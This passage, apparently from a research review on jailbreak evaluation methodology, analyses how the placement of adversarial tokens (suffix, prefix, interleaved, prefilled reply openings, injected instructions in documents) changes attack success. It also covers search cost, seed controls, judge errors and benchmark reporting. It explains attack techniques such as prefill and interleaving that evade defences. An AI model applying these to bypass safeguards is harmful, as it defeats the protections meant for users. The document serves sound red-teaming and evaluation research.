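| Call with the instruction | Followed | Reached but not followed | Not reached | Success, all runs | Success, runs that reached it |
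|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

Across all runs, the success rate fell by two-thirds between the first call and the second. Among the runs that reached the instruction, it fell only from 67% to 57%, and the second figure comes from just seven runs. The rate across all runs describes the risk to this agent on these tasks, while the rate among runs that reached the instruction comes closer to measuring how the model responds to the instruction's position.

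Other studies agree more about where in a text an instruction works best than about when in a task it does. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tests models that review scientific papers, reports that instructions at the bottom of a paper worked much better than those at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that instructions succeeded more often in later fields of a tool's result, but at earlier steps of the agent's task. Guo and colleagues found that the order in which agents read their sources made little difference. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which shows instructions to agents through screenshots, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late instructions and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones.

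The accuracy of injection detectors can also depend on position. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) describes detectors that were each trained on instructions in only one position, either the start, middle or end of a text. They did well at that position and much worse elsewhere, although the ones trained on the middle generalised better. Position made little difference to the detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), which was less than half a percentage point more accurate at the beginning of a text than in the middle on all four test sets.

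A test of documents or tool results should cover the start, middle and end of the attacker's passage, in each kind of source the attacker could write to. It should also record whether the model reached the passage.

### The start of the reply

Some interfaces let the caller write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use this feature, called prefilling, to control the format of an answer. An attacker can use it to write a compliant opening directly, instead of using GCG to search for tokens that make one likely.

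Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, tested the same kind of readable, compliant opening at the end of the user's message and at the start of the reply. Moving it to the reply raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 48%. Their headline result attributes a rise to 69% to this move, but the detailed results show that the 69% version also replaces the user's question.

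The same problem affects their result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The headline comparison gives 0% for the end of the message and 53% for the start of the reply, but changing only the position gave 2%. The researchers think a filter on the service was catching the original question. Nearly all of the gain on GPT-3.5 therefore depended on hiding the question, although the start of the reply was a much stronger position on Llama 3.

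Newer open models are vulnerable too. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 types of opening, with five versions of each, on 50 models. On most of the large recent models, at least one opening worked for nearly every request. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75% of requests.

For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without an opening. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. An evaluator who compared the score for 115 openings with the score for a single plain request would have attributed much of the effect of repetition to the openings.

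Whether to include this position depends on the interface. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can set the start of the reply. For hosted models, the rules vary:

- Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* describes the feature for Qwen models.
- Huawei Cloud offers it through its model service, and its instructions from August 2026 list the settings that a caller must add.
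- LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide to a library that connects to many providers, lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting it.
- Anthropic once recommended the technique, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, but its newer models no longer allow it. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a request with a prefilled reply returns an error on both of those models, as it did on Claude Fable 5.

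Because these rules change, a tester should check the interface with a harmless request. For example, they could ask for the soup of the day, set the reply to begin "Today's soup is", and see whether the model finishes the sentence. If it starts a new reply instead, the service has probably treated the supplied text as an earlier message.

The score for the start of the model's reply should be reported separately from the scores for positions in the user's message. Someone using an ordinary chat window cannot write the start of the reply, so combining the scores would overstate what that person can do.

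### A minimum set of positions

For an attacker who controls the whole user message, four placements cover the main differences that earlier studies found.

| Placement | Soup request with tokens A, B and C | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Share the soup recipe A B C | Comparison with earlier tests, and the strongest position on some models |
| Prefix | A B C Share the soup recipe | Tokens that can affect how the model processes every word of the request |
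| Middle | Share the A B C soup recipe | A block inside the request, away from both ends |
| Interleaved | A Share the B soup recipe C | Tokens that no longer form a block |

Tests need to include the suffix position so that readers can compare the new scores with published ones. They should also include the prefix position, because it outperformed the suffix on Qwen in tests by Eddoubi and colleagues.

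The middle placement is a control for the interleaved one, because the gains that Jeong and colleagues found could come from moving tokens into the request or from separating them. The interleaved placement is the best test of defences that search for a single block of tokens.

All four placements should use the same number of adversarial tokens, the same target reply and the same judge. The tester should also fix the rule for choosing slots in advance. For the middle placement, the tester can use the slot halfway through the request, or the nearest one that does not split a word. If a defence protects a known stretch of text, such as the last 20 tokens, a slot just outside that stretch is worth adding.

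An even spread is the simplest interleaved arrangement for another laboratory to reproduce. A request of 16 tokens has 17 slots, so 20 adversarial tokens would fill each slot once and leave three to distribute by a stated rule. Testers who want a stronger attack could shortlist slots with the Vulnerable Slot Score, which adds about 200 milliseconds per request. In either case, inserting the tokens from the last slot to the first, as Jeong and colleagues do, keeps the numbering of the remaining slots unchanged.

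The suffix is the easiest position to test with common software. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an implementation of GCG, puts the adversarial string straight after the user's message by default. To test a prefix or middle position, the tester only has to type a placeholder there. The instructions describe one placeholder for one string, so interleaving requires other code, such as the implementation that Jeong and colleagues released. Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks*, part of the documentation for its testing toolkit PyRIT, describes GCG only as a way to generate suffixes for prompts.

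Default settings can also change how long an attack searches. nanoGCG runs 250 steps by default, half as many as the original GCG experiments. Anyone comparing a new prefix score with a published suffix score should check that both searches ran for the same number of steps.

### Moving finished tokens or searching again

The way to test another position that takes the least compute is to move tokens from a finished search. With 100 requests and three new placements, this requires generating and judging 300 replies. Running new searches at those placements would take 300 full GCG runs, each with 256,000 trial prompts.

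Moving an adversarial string to a new position can reveal a weakness there, but if the moved string fails, that is only weak evidence that the position is safe. On Qwen, Eddoubi and colleagues gained almost nothing by moving finished suffixes to the front, but they gained a lot by running the search again with the string at the front.

Searching again at every position, with the same number of steps each time, is a fairer test of the worst case than moving tokens. Moving tokens is a useful first check, and the right test when an attacker has copied a published suffix and can rearrange the prompt but cannot run a search, which is a narrower threat.

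Moving tokens can also change them. Most chatbots accept text, which the software then splits into tokens. If an adversarial token "up" lands directly after "so", the software may encode both as the single token "soup", and the model will receive a token sequence that the search never tested. The tester should convert the finished prompt to text, split the whole conversation into tokens again, and check that the adversarial tokens are still there.

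Some candidate prompts contain token sequences that no typed text can produce, and this happens often enough to affect results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing attacks, examined 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Older software checked only the suffix. Checking the whole conversation ruled out another 2% of candidates, and the problem affected 94% of runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible to type.

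Those checks involved suffixes, which touch other text in only two places, at the end of the request and the start of the template. Twenty tokens inserted in 20 separate slots can touch other text in 40 places. Interleaved attacks may therefore lose more candidates this way, and a tester who skips the check could overestimate how well they work.

### Why some positions cost more

A step of GCG takes longer at the front of a prompt than at the end. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token, which are lists of numbers that later tokens use when they attend to it. With causal attention, nothing after a token can change its key or value. During a suffix search, the software can therefore compute the request's keys and values once, store them, and reuse them for every candidate, which is called key-value caching.

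Caching saves much less computation in a prefix search. Each new candidate changes the tokens at the front, which can change the keys and values of every token after them, so the model has to process the whole request again.

Let c be the number of tokens from the suffix onward, including the adversarial tokens, the closing template and the target reply. Let m be the number of fixed tokens between the first adversarial token and the end of the user's message. The number of tokens to process for each candidate, relative to a suffix search, is

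relative cost = (m + c) / c

With c = 45, the costs for a short request and a long message are as follows.

| Placement | Tokens per candidate, 40-token request | Relative cost | Tokens per candidate, 2,000-token message | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 45 | 1.0 | 45 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 65 | 1.4 | 1,045 | 23 |
| Prefix | 85 | 1.9 | 2,045 | 45 |
| Interleaved from the front | 85 | 1.9 | 2,045 | 45 |

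Only text after the first adversarial token adds to the computation. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens makes little difference to the comparison, because it comes before the user's message and the software can cache it for all four placements. The large ratios apply when the adversarial tokens come before a long text, such as a document pasted into the message.

These ratios count tokens processed, and the ratios of running time are somewhat different. New tokens still have to attend to the stored ones, so a suffix after a long text takes more computation than its token count suggests. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, give the computation for attention as proportional to c(2m + c) with caching and (m + c)² without it. For the 2,000-token message, attention therefore takes about 23 times as much computation for a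 prefix as for a suffix. The ratio for the whole model should fall between 23 and 45.

For shorter requests, the token count seems to be a good guide to search time. In HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average request has 78.4 tokens and the average target reply has 93.3. With a 20-token suffix, and ignoring the template, caching the request cuts the tokens processed per candidate from 191.7 to 113.3, or by 41%. Wang and colleagues measured a time saving of about 40% across six attacks and five models. A prefix search on these requests should therefore take about 1.7 times as long as a suffix search.

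Because a prefix search takes more computing time per step, a tester has to choose between giving each search the same number of steps and giving each the same computing time. If each search gets 500 steps, the prefix uses more computing time. If each gets the same computing time, a prefix search has about 265 steps on the 40-token request and as few as 11 on the 2,000-token message. Equal steps are better for finding out how strong an attack each position allows, while equal computing time suits a threat model in which the attacker has a fixed amount of computing time. AdversariaLLM records the number of model runs, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations, so a tester who uses it can report the comparison both ways.

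### A staged test

A full test with four placements, three random seeds and 100 requests takes 1,200 searches. (A seed fixes the random choices in a search, and repeating with new seeds shows how much luck affects the score.) At 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, that is

4 × 3 × 100 × 500 × 512 = 307,200,000

candidate evaluations. For a rough idea of the time, Wang, Chen and colleagues report that GCG took about 15.6 hours on 100 requests for Llama-3-8B, using three A6000 graphics cards. At that rate, 1,200 suffix searches would take nearly eight days, and prefixes would add to this.

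The design below first tests every placement briefly, then uses most of the budget on the suffix and the strongest other placement. Testing every placement in full would spend much of the effort on weak ones.

| Stage | Work | Searches | Candidate evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a suffix on all 100 requests, with one seed | 100 | 25.6 million |
| 2 | Move each finished suffix to the other three placements | 0 | None, but 300 replies to judge |
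| 3 | Search at the other three placements on 20 random requests | 60 | 15.4 million |
| 4 | On the other 80 requests, complete three seeds for the suffix and the best rival | 400 | 102.4 million |
| Total | | 560 | 143.4 million |

This takes 47% of the compute needed for the full test. The searches in the third stage should run for all 500 steps, because shorter ones could favour positions where GCG makes quick progress. The final comparison leaves out the 20 trial requests because the rival position was chosen for doing well on them, so including them would make it look better than it is.

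Twenty requests are enough to detect a large difference but can easily miss a moderate one. If prefixes succeed on 60% of requests and middle blocks on 45%, and the results are independent, the prefix would still do worse in about one trial in eight. If the success counts of two placements differ by no more than two, it is safer to include both in the last stage, which brings the total to 800 searches, two-thirds of the number in the full test. A placement where many moved suffixes worked in the second stage is also worth including, even if it did poorly in the trial.

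An evaluator who needs only union coverage, the share of requests that at least one placement can break, can save more compute by dropping each request as soon as one attack succeeds. On a model like Qwen, where suffixes broke 45 of 100 requests, the prefix search would need to cover only the other 55. But the evaluator would then have no prefix success rate for the full set, and so could not tell which position is stronger.

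If the test includes a defence, the third stage should run on both the defended and undefended models, because a defence can change which position is strongest. This seems to have happened with the film-review classifier.

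## Separating the effect of position from luck and judging errors

A test that counts success at either of two positions gives the attacker two attempts, and a second attempt would raise the attack success rate even if position made no difference. A fair comparison would allow two searches at the usual position. Luck is very unlikely to explain the largest gains from moving the tokens. When Jeong and colleagues repeated one comparison with five random seeds, interleaved tokens beat suffixes by an average of 26 percentage points. Judging errors are harder to rule out because they can depend on position. For one attack, human reviewers rejected 3% of the suffix successes that GPT-4 had accepted, but 35% of the interleaved ones.

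### What a second attempt adds

GCG tries replacements at random, so a search that fails on a request may succeed with a new seed. Let θ be a request's chance of falling to one attempt. If attempts are independent, the request survives k of them with probability (1 − θ)^k. The share of requests that fall to at least one attempt is therefore

union success = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k]

where E stands for the average over all requests. For two attempts, the gain over one is

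gain = E[θ(1 − θ)] = m(1 − m) − Var(θ)

where m is the success rate of a single attempt and Var(θ) is the variance of θ across requests. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if every request either always falls or never does.

Suppose a single attempt succeeds on 40% of requests. A second attempt adds 24 points if every request has the same 40% chance, but 15 points if half the requests have a 70% chance and the other half 10%. The expected score of a single run is 40% in both cases, so one run cannot show how much of a two-position score comes from the extra attempt.

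In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to predict how success grows with repetition. They found that extra attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. A model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals when each had one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. Neither attack is GCG, but the ranking of two token positions could also depend on the number of searches at each.

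This objection applies to the "Both" scores of Eddoubi and colleagues, which are union scores with k = 2, and therefore to the gain on Vicuna from also trying prefixes at the end of the prompt. It does not apply to their main result on Qwen, where prefixes beat suffixes with one attempt each.

### Giving both sides the same number of attempts

To measure the effect of position, a tester can give the standard suffix attack as many attempts as the attack that varies position. If the test tries k positions once each, the control runs k suffix searches with different seeds. Every search gets the same number of tokens and steps, and the judge scores the same number of replies from each attack.

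With two positions, the expected difference between the test and its control is

E[(1 − θs)(θp − θs)]

where θs and θp are a request's chances of falling to one suffix search and to one prefix search. If the two chances are equal for every request, the difference is zero, however high the union score is. The factor (1 − θs) means that a better position counts for most on requests that suffixes usually fail on.

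The invented numbers below show three models on which a single suffix search succeeds on 42 of 100 requests:

- **No effect of position:** 40 requests each fall to 90% of searches, and the other 60 fall to 10%.
- **Front is stronger:** the same, except that 20 of the 60 hard requests fall to 60% of prefix searches.
- **Ends suit different requests:** 25 requests fall to 90% of searches at either end. Another 15 fall to 90% of suffix searches but 10% of prefix searches, and for 15 more the rates are reversed. The remaining 45 fall to 10% of searches at either end.

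| Searches per request | No effect of position | Front is stronger | Ends suit different requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suffix | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| One prefix | 42% | 52% | 42% |
| Two suffixes | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Two prefixes | 51% | 64% | 51% |
| One of each | 51% | 60% | 61% |

Comparing "one suffix" with "one of each" would show gains of 9, 18 and 19 points, but on every model 9 of those points come from having a second attempt. When the front is the stronger position, two prefix searches beat one of each, so the attacker does best to use only prefixes. Trying both positions beats repeating either one only when prefixes and suffixes work on different requests.

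Moving a finished string needs a different control, because the move adds one extra reply but no extra search. A matching control would be to test another string from the same suffix search, such as the best one from 50 steps earlier, at the end of the prompt. On Vicuna, moved suffixes broke six extra requests, and a second string tested this way might have broken as many.

Jeong and colleagues' searches could stop as soon as GPT-4 accepted a reply, so a single search could hide many attempts to get past the judge. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) call such tests "many-trial" and argue that researchers should keep them separate from tests that judge one finished prompt. Each extra reply adds another chance of a judging error. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, checking 100 failed replies gives a 63% chance of at least one false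 success.

### What five seeds show

Jeong and colleagues ran plain GCG with five seeds at each placement. They do not name the model with these results, but the seed 42 scores match those they report elsewhere for Llama-2-7B.

| Seed | Suffix, human review | Interleaved, human review | Suffix, GPT-4 | Interleaved, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 82% | 76% | 98% |
| 1 | 46% | 70% | 78% | 94% |
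| 2 | 68% | 86% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 62% | 84% | 74% | 94% |
| 42 | 52% | 82% | 66% | 96% |
| Mean | 54.4% | 80.8% | 75.2% | 95.6% |
| Standard deviation | 10.3 points | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 1.7 points |

After human review, interleaved tokens lead suffix tokens by 26.4 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 39 points. Even the worst interleaved run (70%) beat the best suffix run (68%). If placement made no difference, the five interleaved runs would take the top five places about once in 252 experiments. Seed noise therefore cannot plausibly explain a gain this large on this model.

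A 5-point gain between single runs could be luck. The five suffix runs differed only in their seed, yet nine of the ten pairs of scores are at least 6 points apart. The 6-point gain from interleaving on Vicuna came from one run of each placement. With as much noise as in the table, a tester would need about 45 runs of each placement to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain. Testing more requests would also reduce the noise.

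The suffix scores vary more than expected from luck in the search alone. If each request's search succeeds or fails independently, a score on 50 requests that averages 54.4% has a standard deviation of at most 7.0 points, but the observed standard deviation is 10.3. Five runs could produce that by chance, but the human review may also have added noise. For suffixes, it lowered the scores by 32 points with seeds 0 and 1, and by 12 to 14 points with the other seeds. Seeds 0 and 1 also lost the most from review when the tokens were interleaved. Perhaps the reviewers were stricter with those runs. Shuffling the replies from all ten runs into one batch before review could have prevented this.

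### Comparing positions request by request

A score also depends on which requests the test happened to include. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report their success rates with Wilson intervals, which still work when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p on n requests, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The next table gives the intervals for 50 requests, 100 requests and all 520 in AdvBench.

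| Observed rate | 50 requests | 100 requests | 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–7% | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| 50% | 37–63% | 40–60% | 46–54% |
| 80% | 67–89% | 71–87% | 76–83% |

These intervals suit a single score but are a poor way to compare two positions, because both scores come from the same requests, and a request that is hard at one position is often hard at the other. A paired analysis accounts for this by using only the requests whose outcomes differ between the two positions.

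Let b be the number of requests for which the attack succeeds only at the new position, and c the number for which it succeeds only at the end. If position makes no difference, each of these requests is equally likely to land in either group. McNemar's test gives the probability (the p-value), under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose a new position succeeds on 30 of 50 requests and the suffix on 25. If the new position succeeds on five requests where the suffix fails, and never fails where the suffix succeeds, the p-value is 0.06. If those counts are 15 and ten instead, the scores are the same but the p-value is 0.42. The smallest gain that can pass the usual threshold of 0.05 is six requests, with no failures where the suffix succeeds. In a single run, a gain of less than 12 percentage points on 50 requests, or less than 6 on 100, therefore cannot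 pass.

Neither position study lists its results by request, but the totals limit how far the successes can overlap, which puts bounds on the p-values.

| Comparison | Net gain | p-value with most overlap | p-value with least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved over suffix, Llama-2-7B | 14 of 50 requests | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Prefix over suffix, Qwen | 15 of 100 requests | 0.00006 | 0.15 |
| Interleaved over suffix, Vicuna | 3 of 50 requests | 0.25 | 0.63 |

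The Llama 2 gain is statistically significant however much the successes at the front and the end overlap, while the Vicuna gain is not significant. The Qwen result depends on which requests succeeded at each position, and that list is missing. If the successes overlapped only as often as chance predicts, the p-value for Qwen would be about 0.05. Attacks on easy requests tend to succeed at both positions, so the true overlap is probably larger and the evidence stronger.

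The test assumes a separate search for each request. If one universal string is used for all requests, the test would badly overstate the evidence, because a single lucky search affects every result. In that case, the tester should repeat the whole search and treat each run as one observation.

With several seeds per request, the tester can calculate each request's success rate at each position and average the difference between positions over all requests. Resampling the requests with replacement and recalculating this average a few thousand times gives a confidence interval. If the tester picks the best of several positions, they should choose it with one set of seeds and score it with a fresh set, so that lucky results in the first set do not inflate its score.

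### Settings, replies and training runs

Small differences in software can change a GCG score as much as a change of position. Beyer and colleagues ran standard GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%. A prefix score from one laboratory and a suffix score from another could easily differ by 14 points because of such choices.

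Monteuuis and colleagues used five seeds to test four other jailbreak attacks, which work by sending prompts and reading the replies. The success rate usually varied by no more than 20 points across seeds. In one group of tests it varied by 50 points, which they attribute partly to having only ten prompts, although they report 1,000 in their appendix. They left GCG to future work.

They also sent harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each, at a temperature of zero (greedy decoding). Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were identical 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's were identical only 58.5% of the time. Resending the same prompt to a hosted model can therefore count as a new attempt. A test that moves a string to a second position should also resend the prompt with the string in its original position, to measure how many successes come from repetition alone.

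A position may also appear weak because of chance in how one particular model was trained. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared 150 small models, each with about a billion parameters. They used 25 training datasets, three random seeds for pretraining and two for the safety training that followed.

They then tested 91 handwritten jailbreak templates. When two models differed only in the seed for safety training, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs. With a new pretraining seed, this fell to 27%. Part of the drop could come from changes in the order of templates that work almost equally well, but the full results show a similar pattern. Across individual prompts, non-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.81 between models that shared only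 the data.

Chang and colleagues did not vary token position or use GCG. But if positions behave like templates, a result such as the prefix advantage on Qwen would be weak evidence about models other than the released one, even those trained in the same way. Using more search seeds would not reveal this, because every search attacks the same copy of the model.

### Plain requests and random tokens

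The Vicuna transfer results lack two controls, plain requests and random tokens, that would show how much of a score comes from the search. The random tokens should come from the vocabulary that GCG may use and match the optimised tokens in number and position. Each request needs several random draws, because a single draw could be unusually good or bad. The judge should also score the same number of replies in each condition, so if GCG is scored on replies to 20 prompts per request, the random tokens should be too.

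Here is an invented set of results for one model.

| Condition | Front | End |
|---|---|---|
| No added tokens | 5% | 5% |
| Random tokens | 25% | 6% |
| Optimised tokens | 60% | 45% |
| Added by the search | 35 points | 39 points |

The attack succeeds more often at the front (60%), but the search raises the success rate slightly more at the end (39 points, against 35 at the front). This model is generally weak to unfamiliar text before a request, and optimisation builds on that weakness. The 60% success rate is relevant to deciding whether to release the model, and the gains of 35 and 39 points are relevant to studying where GCG works best.

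For interleaved tokens, random insertions at the same slots also show how often breaking up the request stops the model from refusing, and how often it stops the model from understanding the request.

### When judging errors depend on position

Adding tokens inside a request can garble it. Jeong and colleagues saw this when they adjusted how evenly their method spreads tokens over the slots. When it spread them too widely, the tokens disrupted important parts of the request and the replies often went off topic. In one example, the reply opens with GCG's compliant target phrase, then gives a meaningless answer built around a computing term from the added tokens.

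For plain GCG, judging errors were about equally common at both placements. On Qwen, human review cut both scores from 98% to 68%. Across all six models, reviewers rejected 17% of the suffix attacks that GPT-4 had judged successful and 15% of the interleaved ones.

The errors were very uneven for GBDA, the older gradient-based attack in the same study.

| Model | Suffix, GPT-4 | Suffix, human review | Interleaved, GPT-4 | Interleaved, human review |
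|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 6% | 66% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 22% | 92% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 70% | 98% | 74% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 14% | 84% | 34% |
| Average | 21.0% | 20.3% | 61.7% | 40.0% |

Interleaving raised GBDA's success rate by an average of 41 percentage points when GPT-4 judged the responses, but by only 20 after human review. On Qwen, human reviewers rejected 25 of the 42 interleaved successes and none of the seven suffix successes. A study that relied on GPT-4 alone would have reported about twice the true benefit of interleaving, and running more seeds would not have corrected the error.

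Early stopping, which the GBDA searches did not use, may explain why GCG did not show the same pattern. Early stopping favours replies that fool GPT-4, regardless of where the tokens are.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) proposes correcting the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision (the share of accepted replies that people confirm). In one of its comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. In a test of position, the evaluator has to measure precision separately for each placement. In the GBDA results, precision was 97% for suffixes and 65% for interleaved tokens, so a single average would be wrong for both.

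The same paper reports that four widely used judges did little better than chance at matching human labels on replies to five attacks, including GCG. This understates how well the judges do in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already accepted, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But it does show that using one more automated judge to check replies that StrongREJECT has accepted is a weak check. Agreement among the judges did not help much either, since they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

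### Checking the reply against the original request

A better check compares the reply with the request as it stood before anyone added tokens. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, count a jailbreak as successful only if the model understood the original request and answered it completely. Their judge works in three steps:

1. Identify what the original request asks for.
2. Summarise what the reply provides.
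3. Decide whether the summary satisfies the request.

Suppose the restaurant's chatbot receives "Share the A soup B recipe" and replies, "Sure, here is the soup recipe. A recipe is a list of steps for making a dish." The reply opens with the text GCG was optimizing for, and a judge that looks for refusals would count it as a success. But the reply contains no recipe, so it fails the third step.

Huang and colleagues tested several judges on 330 replies that contained no obvious refusal. The three steps alone agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. A fuller version, which first removes irrelevant text, agreed 97% of the time, while eight existing methods ranged from 29% to 81%. But only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that labelled every reply a failure would have scored 78%. StrongREJECT scored 81% but found only a quarter of the real successes. An evaluator therefore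 needs to know how often a judge misses real successes and how often it counts failures as successes, as well as its overall accuracy.

The judge should also give the same verdict each time it rates the same reply. Monteuuis and colleagues had judges rate each attack ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts agreed. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so random variation in the judge had caused it. A judge at temperature zero can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

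Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a small sample of replies, such as 100, for every new attack or defence. In a test of position, the sample should include replies from every placement. Reviewers should see each original request with its reply, in random order and without the adversarial prompt, so that they cannot tell where the tokens were.

The sample should include both replies that the automated judge accepted and replies that it rejected. Jeong and colleagues' reviewers checked only accepted replies, so their corrected scores remove false successes but cannot restore real successes that GPT-4 wrongly rejected. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected more successes at one placement than at the other, the comparison would still be biased.

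## What a benchmark that varies position needs to report

The best-known jailbreak benchmarks run GCG only with suffixes, and as of December 2026 no general jailbreak benchmark appears to vary the position of optimised tokens. A benchmark that did would need to report the success rate at each position, the highest rate, and the result for every request. Two summary measures from a 2026 paper, variant sensitivity and union coverage, are easy to misread when the variants are positions. For example, the defence halved variant sensitivity on the film-review classifier, but the suffix score became a worse guide to the highest rate.

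### Where existing benchmarks put the tokens

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models. Seven of the attacks, three versions of GCG and four older methods, search for individual tokens, and all seven place them in a suffix. One of the older methods is the trigger attack of Wallace and colleagues, who had put their film-review triggers at the front.

HarmBench defines its threat models by the attacker's access to the model (none, queries only, or the weights), not by which parts of the prompt the attacker can write. It also includes 100 requests with a supporting passage. In these prompts, an attacker could place tokens before the passage, after it, or between the passage and the request. Mazeika and colleagues added key-value caching to GCG to speed up suffix searches on these longer prompts.

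HarmBench standardised another neglected setting, the length of the model's replies. With a judge that looks for refusal phrases, changing this length could move the success rate by up to 30 percentage points, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 tokens. This works because the tester chooses the reply length. Fixing the position also makes scores comparable, but it leaves out some of the attacker's options because the attacker chooses the position.

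Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) set up *JailbreakBench*, a public leaderboard for attacks on 100 requests. They ran GCG with one suffix per request, but other researchers can submit their own attacks. The rules forbid changing the system prompt or writing the start of the reply, but they don't restrict the user's message, so prefix and interleaved attacks are allowed. Submitters give the method's name, its threat model (black-box, white-box or transfer) and a free-form list of settings, but the form has no separate field for position. On the 2024 leaderboard, the only sign of GCG's position was the phrase "Suffix attack" in the notes column.

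JailbreakBench publishes each request, the full attack prompt and the judge's verdict. A reader can compare the request with the prompt to see where the adversarial tokens were during the test, but not where they were during the search that produced the prompt. The verdicts show which requests several attacks succeeded on.

Newer work also keeps the position fixed. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models and classified attacks by risk, subject area and attack type. Its own search adds a learned block in front of the prompt and changes tokens within that block. One of its attack types is "prefix injection", but researchers normally use that name for telling a model to begin its reply with certain words. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks and ran GCG with a 20-token suffix.

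The agent test by Guo and colleagues, which puts readable instructions at the start, middle and end of documents, is the closest to a benchmark of position. Beyer and colleagues call for larger sets of requests and name MLCommons' AILuminate as a step in that direction. More requests would make each score more precise, but a score from suffix attacks would still not measure robustness to attacks at other positions.

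### Two measures for attacks with several versions

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* argues that one success rate cannot describe an attack with adjustable settings. Researchers often publish the rate for their best setting, and later papers use it as the baseline. Readers cannot tell whether other settings do nearly as well or succeed on requests where the best setting fails. The paper lists suffix length, search steps and random seed as GCG's settings, but does not include position.

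It proposes two measures to publish beside the usual rate:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

union coverage = requests that at least one setting breaks / all requests

Variant sensitivity is 0 when every setting has the same success rate, and near 1 when the best setting's rate is far above the average.

The main example is PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds, using the target's replies as feedback. The researchers measured its success rate on Mistral-7B with 100 HarmBench requests, trying three instruction templates for the second model and one to three rounds.

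| Template | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one template | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best setting reached 69%, and the mean of all nine was 39.7%, so variant sensitivity was (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. Union coverage was 88%, or 19 points above the best setting.

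Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. With only the three-round attacks, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls to 0.14. If the tester added nine settings that never worked, the sensitivity would rise to 0.71, although neither the attack nor the model had changed. A one-round attack is a shorter version of a three-round one, so including it does little to measure how much the choice of template matters.

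The paper's other example, bijection learning, has the same problem. This attack teaches the model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. Over 36 settings on Mistral-7B, the best success rate was 81%, the mean was 16% and the sensitivity was 0.80. But the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was in plain English. The six settings that changed no letters had a mean of 66% and a sensitivity of only 0.19. So a test like this also needs to report the success rate for plain requests.

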